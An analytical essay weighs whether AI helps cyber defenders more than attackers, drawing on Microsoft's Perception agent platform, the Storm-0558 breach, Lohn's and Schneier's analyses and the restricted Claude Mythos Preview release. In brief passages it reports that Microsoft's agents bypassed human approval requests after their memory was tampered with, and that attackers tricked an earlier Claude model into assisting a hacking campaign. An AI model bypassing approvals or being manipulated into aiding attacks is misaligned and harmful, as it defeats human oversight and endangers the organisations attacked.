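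Microsoft now sells a product, Perception, that is close to what Bell described in 2023. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), it is the first major security product developed under Gallot, Bell's successor. Its red agents look for ways in, blue agents investigate alerts and green agents fix problems. Microsoft's *Rethinking security for the age of AI* explains that the agents share a constantly updated picture of a company's accounts, devices and connections, so they don't have to piece it together from raw signals every time.

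Perception left its trial phase in November 2026. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview*, reports that four blue agents and one reconnaissance agent are generally available, while some other features remain in preview. Microsoft (2026) says one of the blue agents can sort through about 80% of the alerts in a typical queue. That figure measures how many alerts the agent can handle but not how often it is right, and the email example shows that accuracy matters a great deal.

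Microsoft's post also attributes the urgency to faster attacks. A phishing campaign a year earlier took about fourteen days, while a comparable recent one took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targets to 3,000. Even so, Perception still needs a person to approve any high-impact action. David Weston, a Microsoft security executive, says the company has to "earn the right" to give its agents more freedom.

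This is sensible, but it means the defender's system runs at machine speed only until it needs a person's approval. Requiring approval doesn't always protect much, either. Microsoft (2026) reports that in its own test attacks, people ignored approval requests, and agents bypassed them after someone had tampered with the agents' memory. Defenders can act very fast when they let software act alone. In February 2025, defenses stopped an attack on a global shipping firm 68 seconds after the ransomware began encrypting files. A wrong decision there would also do less harm than, say, an agent wrongly shutting down a hospital's network.

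### Making the field bigger

Bell said at the Barclays conference that companies have to react to attacks, but that reacting "really won't diminish the problem", because attackers keep inventing new ones. He thought that making the system itself much harder to attack would diminish it.

Bell compares cyber defense to a soccer game in which the defender owns the field, and so can make the pitch 20 miles long and the goal tiny. The long pitch stands for the many steps an intruder has to take, each of which is a chance to fail or get caught. The tiny goal stands for the small number of accounts that lead to anything valuable. With both in place, the defender doesn't have to be brilliant at stopping attacks at the last step.

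Bell wanted to treat the network as a graph. Every account, device and application is a point, and two points are linked if someone who controls one can get into the other. He wanted defenders to start with the graph that Microsoft's test attackers had built and keep "clipping the connections" until only those the business needed were left.

The Midnight Blizzard attack is a good example, because the Russian hackers followed a path that should not have existed. In simplified form, it looked like this:

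> guessed password → old test account → old test application → Microsoft's corporate systems → executives' email

The test application had access to the corporate systems that it no longer needed. Without that access, the path ends early:

> guessed password → old test account → old test application

The hackers can still guess the password and take over the account, but they can't get to anybody's email this way. This works even if no one notices the attack, and however clever the attacker's AI is, provided there is no other path to the email. Microsoft's test attackers say AI mostly makes existing paths easier to find and use rather than creating a new class of attack, which makes it more valuable to remove those paths first.

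The remedy is hard to carry out. Somebody once needed each of those links, and cutting the wrong one stops a company's own staff from working. The company also has to know that a link exists before it can cut it. Even Microsoft, which has more signals than anyone, left this link in place until the hackers used it.

### Who saw Storm-0558

The 2023 break-in by Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for a Chinese hacking group, is the best test of whether defenders see everything. The group got into the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. When someone logs in, Microsoft's systems issue a token, a digital pass, and sign it with a secret key. Storm-0558 had obtained one of these keys, so it could make its own tokens. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw made Microsoft's business email accept it too.

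According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board, the State Department's SOC discovered the intrusion through a detection rule it had written itself and nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule searched a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records when a program opens messages in a mailbox, and it triggered an alert on June 15, 2023. The rule had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have been innocent, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft the next day.

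The State Department had that log only because it paid for a more expensive license. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said they knew of no other log that would have revealed the intrusion. Customers with cheaper licenses therefore had little chance of noticing that intruders were reading their email.

Microsoft didn't notice the theft of the key, and when the board reported in 2024, the company still didn't know how it had happened. The key dated from 2016 and should have been out of use by 2021, but Microsoft had stopped replacing these keys by hand after an outage and had no automatic warning about old ones. Microsoft also didn't notice the forged passes. The board found that other big cloud providers had protections against this that Microsoft lacked.

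The case supports part of Bell's argument. A customer that knew what was normal in its own mailboxes, and had the records to check, used one rule and one log to catch a very capable attacker. But Microsoft, the provider, had 65 trillion signals a day and learned of the intrusion from that customer. Its data didn't help because its systems treated the forged passes as genuine, so the intruders' activity looked normal.

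Microsoft blocked the stolen key and agreed in July 2023 to give more customers the important logs at no extra charge. It also doubled how long it keeps them by default, from 90 days to 180. Under the SFI, it moved its signing keys into hardware designed to prevent copying and began replacing them automatically. The logs make future intruders easier to detect, and the hardware removes a path attackers could use, as Bell recommended.

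In December 2024, Bell told investors, "We know where everything is," meaning that defenders know their own systems and attackers have to explore them. The claim was premature for Microsoft itself, which announced only eleven months later, in *Securing our future* (2025), that it had finished its inventory of network devices. If a company with the equivalent of 35,000 full-time security engineers needed that long to list its network equipment, most of its customers probably don't know where everything is either.

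Bell's essay on double agents, published that same month, includes advice on keeping track of AI agents, which companies wouldn't need if they already knew where everything was. The problem is growing, since Microsoft now reports that 88% of large companies are experimenting with agents. An unlisted agent doesn't appear on the defender's graph, so nobody will think to cut its links, and an intruder may well find it first.

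## How other assessments of AI and cyber defense compare with Bell's

Like Bell, several researchers and agencies have said that defenders benefit from knowing their own systems. Some have examined much more closely than he did when this stops being true.

### Lohn's list

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, doubts that there is a single answer to whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine reasons people have given for thinking defenders have the advantage and nine for thinking attackers do. Lohn examined how AI might strengthen or weaken each one, and found that some effects favor attackers and others favor defenders.

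One of the nine reasons on the defenders' side, that they can observe their networks, is close to Bell's argument. Lohn says companies discard useful records because people can't read them all, but AI can read more and make connections that separate specialists would miss. But he also quotes Rob Joyce, who ran the US National Security Agency's hacking team and thought patient attackers could know a network better than its owners: "We know the technologies that are actually in use in that network."

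Lohn adds that computing power can give defenders an advantage. A defender can run the largest AI model available to it right beside its data. An intruder has to run a small model on the victim's machines or send information out to a larger one, and either could reveal the intruder. But this helps only on systems the defender controls. Anyone can download open-source software and search it for flaws on their own computer, so the defender's computers and records give no advantage there.

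Lohn also imagines a strong defensive AI that finds and fixes a million weaknesses, and a weaker offensive AI that finds only a thousand. The attacker still has a way in if one of the thousand isn't among the million. If each of the attacker's thousand independently has a 99.9% chance of being on the defender's list, the probability that all of them are on it is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. That leaves the attacker a 63% chance of finding at least one weakness the defender missed. If the stronger AI instead finds everything the weaker one does, the attacker has no way in. A real attack may also require several weaknesses in a row, which helps the defender.

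Lohn calls his judgments preliminary and doesn't try to combine them into an overall conclusion. That makes his paper more careful than Bell's argument, though it is hard to imagine what evidence would prove the paper wrong.

### Schneier, Adkins and Evron

The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-authors, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron, are more worried than Bell. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security in October 2025, they argued that AI might "completely" tip a balance that already favored attackers. They reason that even if AI doesn't beat the best human hackers, an advantage in speed, scale, scope or sophistication is enough to let average criminals do what only experts could do before.

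They cite a lot of recent examples. The company XBOW reached the top of a US leaderboard for reporting software flaws after its AI submitted more than 1,000 in a few months. In a US government contest, seven teams' AI systems found 54 flaws in four hours of computing. (The organizers had planted those flaws, so the essay is a bit misleading when it calls them new.)

The authors expect defenders to gain in four overlapping phases. AI first makes vulnerability researchers more productive, and then companies make that research routine. Next, software makers use AI during development to find and fix flaws before a product ships. Finally, organizations patch the software they run without waiting for its maker, which raises difficult questions about who is liable if such a patch breaks something.

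The paper describes all this as speculation. But the order is plausible, because a criminal can use a new tool the day it comes out, while most of these phases require companies to change how they work. Its case for optimism about defenders also depends on fixing flaws, and it doesn't mention Bell's data advantage.

### The NCSC's forecast and its updates

In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The report predicted that AI would improve existing kinds of attack more than it would create new ones. It rated fully automated advanced attacks as unlikely by 2027, and gave only a "remote chance" (about 5% or less in British intelligence usage) that everyone would have access to AI for defense by then. It therefore predicted a "digital divide" between systems that keep up and a large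 number that don't.

The prediction about automation has held up narrowly, because people still made the important decisions in the Chinese campaign that Anthropic reported six months later.

In September 2026, Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chismon started from a saying by the researcher Halvar Flake, that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones political. An attacker loses little if its AI agent breaks something, but a company has a serious problem if its agent shuts down the payroll system.

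Six weeks later, the NCSC took a position much closer to Bell's in its annual review. It said the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" because they own the environment, can monitor and change it, and decide what counts as acceptable behavior. But *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency added that this advantage "is not a given" and takes investment and discipline to realize.

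The two statements are compatible. Owning the field gives defenders an advantage, but Chismon says organizations are slow to use it. Bell mostly leaves out that slowness.

### The international report, Google and Microsoft after Bell

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found good evidence that criminals and governments use AI in attacks, but considered it uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more. The report argues that harmful uses are hard to restrict without slowing down defenders, because the same skills are useful to both sides. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, the blogger foxphilip notes that the 2026 edition could point to real incidents, whereas the 2025 edition had treated the danger as largely hypothetical.

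Google's optimism is closer to Bell's. In a February 2024 paper, *Secure, Empower, Advance*, the company argued that AI could reverse the "defender's dilemma", another name for the asymmetry of the attacker, by letting defenders do more of everything, from analyzing malicious software to fixing flaws. It reported that its Gemini model had fixed 15% of the bugs of one kind that its testing tools had found. That saved its engineers work, but they still had to fix the other 85%, and the result doesn't show how AI affects attackers. Google sells cloud and security services too, so its agreement with Bell isn't independent support. Adkins, who co-wrote the much gloomier essay with Schneier, is a senior security executive at Google.

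Microsoft has been more cautious since Bell left the job in February 2026. It still advertises its trillions of signals, but it also warns about attackers' agents and limits what its own agents can do without approval. Through MDASH, it has also put more effort into finding flaws, which brings it closer to Schneier's view of where defenders have to improve.

### Catching intruders or fixing flaws

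Bell's data argument works best for catching intruders, who leave traces in the company's own records. It applies less well to finding software flaws, because attackers and defenders can often study the same code.

Defenders do have some private information in that contest, such as the records behind MDASH. The maker of a closed product also has its source code, while an attacker usually has only the finished program. But Lohn expects AI to speed up reverse engineering (working out how a finished program works), so the source code will probably become less of an advantage.

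It is hard to tell which contest matters more. Constantin (2026) reports in *NCSC annual review* that 88% of incidents at large British organizations started in one of four ways: attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts and attacks on remote services. Phishing and misused accounts depend more on fooling people or stealing passwords than on flaws in software, but the article doesn't break down the 88% by route. Bell's contest also still matters after an intruder gets in through a flaw, because monitoring can catch the intruder.

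Researchers could review a large sample of damaging break-ins and record how each began and whether the victim had records that could have revealed it in time. They could test the data advantage more directly by having AI attackers face AI defenders on copies of the same network, giving some defenders threat intelligence from many other companies and others only their own records. To measure the overlap in Lohn's example, they could give two AI systems the same code and count how many of the flaws found by one are missed by the other.

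Most existing tests of AI in cybersecurity focus on attack. Epoch AI, a research group, gathered about fifteen AI cybersecurity benchmarks in 2026, and only one, from Microsoft, focused explicitly on defense. That benchmark tests whether a model can turn threat intelligence reports into working detection rules.

### Rich defenders and poor ones

Bell mostly talked about cloud providers and their customers. A small water company with a 20-year-old control system has no large security team, and may not be able to install a fix even if one exists. "We can't patch everything," Paul Chichester of the NCSC said in June 2026, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*. He recommended designing networks so that unpatchable systems are harder to reach. The Record reports that the NCSC also warned that some old technology may no longer be viable if its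 owners can't secure it.

Lohn is more hopeful about small organizations. He argues that if expert-level AI becomes widely available, they could set up their defenses as well as the best big companies do. They might even become harder targets, because they have fewer systems to attack. Whether they can do this depends on the price of the AI and their access to it. A commentary from the defense think tank RUSI warns that defenders will need the best AI tools just to meet the new minimum standard, and that Britain could become dependent on the few firms likely to supply them.

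The British government is trying to provide some of this protection itself. It has set aside £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents for detecting and blocking attacks, and £70 million for a center that will use AI to look for flaws across the economy. These sums are small compared with what malicious cyber activity costs British organizations, which is £14.7 billion a year according to government research. But if the programs work, small organizations will get some of the benefits that Bell expected customers to buy.

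The rate of serious break-ins, broken down by organization size and by whether the organization runs its own servers, would settle the disagreement between Bell and the NCSC. If the rate falls for large cloud customers and rises for everyone else, Bell will have been right about the first group and the NCSC about the second. Insurers probably have the best data, though many small organizations have no cyber insurance.

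### How long the dangerous part lasts

Even if defenders end up with the advantage, the years before that could be bad. AI is finding old software flaws, and a fix protects only those who install it. The fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the software to see what changed.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, describes the coming surge of updates as a "forced correction" for years of neglect. By November 2026 the surge had clearly begun. Richard Horne, the NCSC's head, said developers had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that most servers use. He warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, although experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

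Lohn argues that installing fixes has always taken much longer than writing them, because fixes can crash other systems or require restarts. Companies have reason to be careful, since a faulty CrowdStrike update grounded airlines in 2024. Suppose, for example, that a company gets 10 important fixes a month and takes 60 days to install each one, while attackers need five days to build an exploit.

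| Situation | Fixes | Days exposed per flaw | Total days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 55 | 550 |
| AI cuts exploit time to one day | 10 | 59 | 590 |
| AI also raises the number of fixes to 36 | 36 | 59 | 2,124 |
| The company installs fixes in 10 days | 36 | 9 | 324 |

Attackers never exploit most flaws, so these totals measure opportunities rather than break-ins. In this example, faster attackers make little difference because the company was already slow to install fixes. The number of fixes matters far more, but the company can more than offset an increase by installing them faster. AI that tests whether a fix will break anything might therefore help defenders more than AI that finds another thousand flaws.

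Bell told investors in 2023 that defenders "now finally" had an advantage, but by late 2024 he was describing the long-term outcome instead. The later claim is easier to justify, but it has no date, and it doesn't help a company that gets hacked during the transition.

To see whether the transition is ending, researchers could track how many serious flaws AI finds in well-tested software with the same effort. If the number keeps falling, the supply of flaws is running out. If it doesn't, perhaps because AI is also writing so much new code, the safer period may not arrive. Researchers should also track how soon after a fix is released attackers first exploit the flaw, and how long the fix takes to reach most machines.

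### Who gets the strongest models first

Bell assumed that attackers would have AI too. In April 2026 Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. It gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in credits. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the program as limiting the model to a few major technology companies, which Bell thought were already the best-placed defenders.

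Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It combined the benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits, so Epoch concluded that the jump in exploit-building skill was real.

Epoch was less sure about finding flaws. In April, the number of high-severity and critical flaws recorded for 21 organizations was 142% above its 2025 average, and in May it was 262% above. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said the newest models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought Mythos Preview was as good as elite human researchers, though it didn't find any new kinds of flaw. But these organizations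 were also spending far more on finding flaws than before, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same spending.

The results from curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, support this doubt. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. The results are encouraging for defenders, because they suggest that people can fix a program so thoroughly that even a much stronger model finds little. However, few programs get as much attention as curl.

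The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up from earlier ones, but Quinn reports that AISI couldn't tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. That doubt has since weakened. On December 1, 2026, the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest test network, which had no planted flaw. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC told organizations to put fewer systems on the internet and install fixes within hours.

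The head start was short, because on June 9, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. The company explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that safeguards send some requests to a weaker model. If the safeguards work, attackers can use the model but not most of its hacking ability. But the Chinese group in 2025 had tricked an earlier Claude model into helping, and attackers can also turn to other developers' models.

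Nine weeks is enough time for a big company to fix its own products, but many of its customers take longer to install the fixes. The important comparison is between how long attackers take to get a model as capable as the defenders' best and how long defenders take to find flaws, fix them and install the fixes. The first period could reasonably be measured up to the day a freely downloadable model matches Mythos Preview at building exploits. Someone could settle Epoch's other question by giving old and new models the same budget to search code that no AI has searched before.

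Bell's argument doesn't need restrictions like these to work, which is a point in its favor.

### Most victims fail at the basics

The focus on advanced AI may distract from the real problem of basic security weaknesses. The NCSC says most successful attacks still use stolen passwords, known flaws and tricks on people. Even government-linked hackers often use flaws for which a fix already exists. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also got into real-world systems during security tests, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

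If a company leaves its passwords exposed, it matters little whether attackers or defenders have the better AI. In *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre advises organizations preparing for the newest models to patch often, remove unused software and turn on multifactor authentication, which is mostly advice it could have given ten years ago.

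Bell had a decent answer to this, which was to make products secure by default, because defaults protect people who never look at their settings. His answer wasn't mainly about AI. Microsoft reported in 2022 that organizations using its default protections, which include multifactor authentication, had 80% fewer compromised accounts than its customers overall. The groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large and the mechanism is simple.

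Defaults do less for systems installed years ago, and they can't stop an employee from publishing a password by mistake. They also depend on the seller. Microsoft, for example, charged extra for the logs that exposed Storm-0558. Whitehouse argues that the industry already knows how to make secure products but has too little commercial incentive to do it. AI won't change that incentive by itself, but legal liability might, and the British government plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by insecure products.

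A software company could measure how much defaults help by switching on a protection for a random half of the customers who have never changed the setting, then comparing break-ins between the two halves a year later. It could also give another group a free AI security assistant and see whether the assistant or the default prevents more break-ins per dollar.
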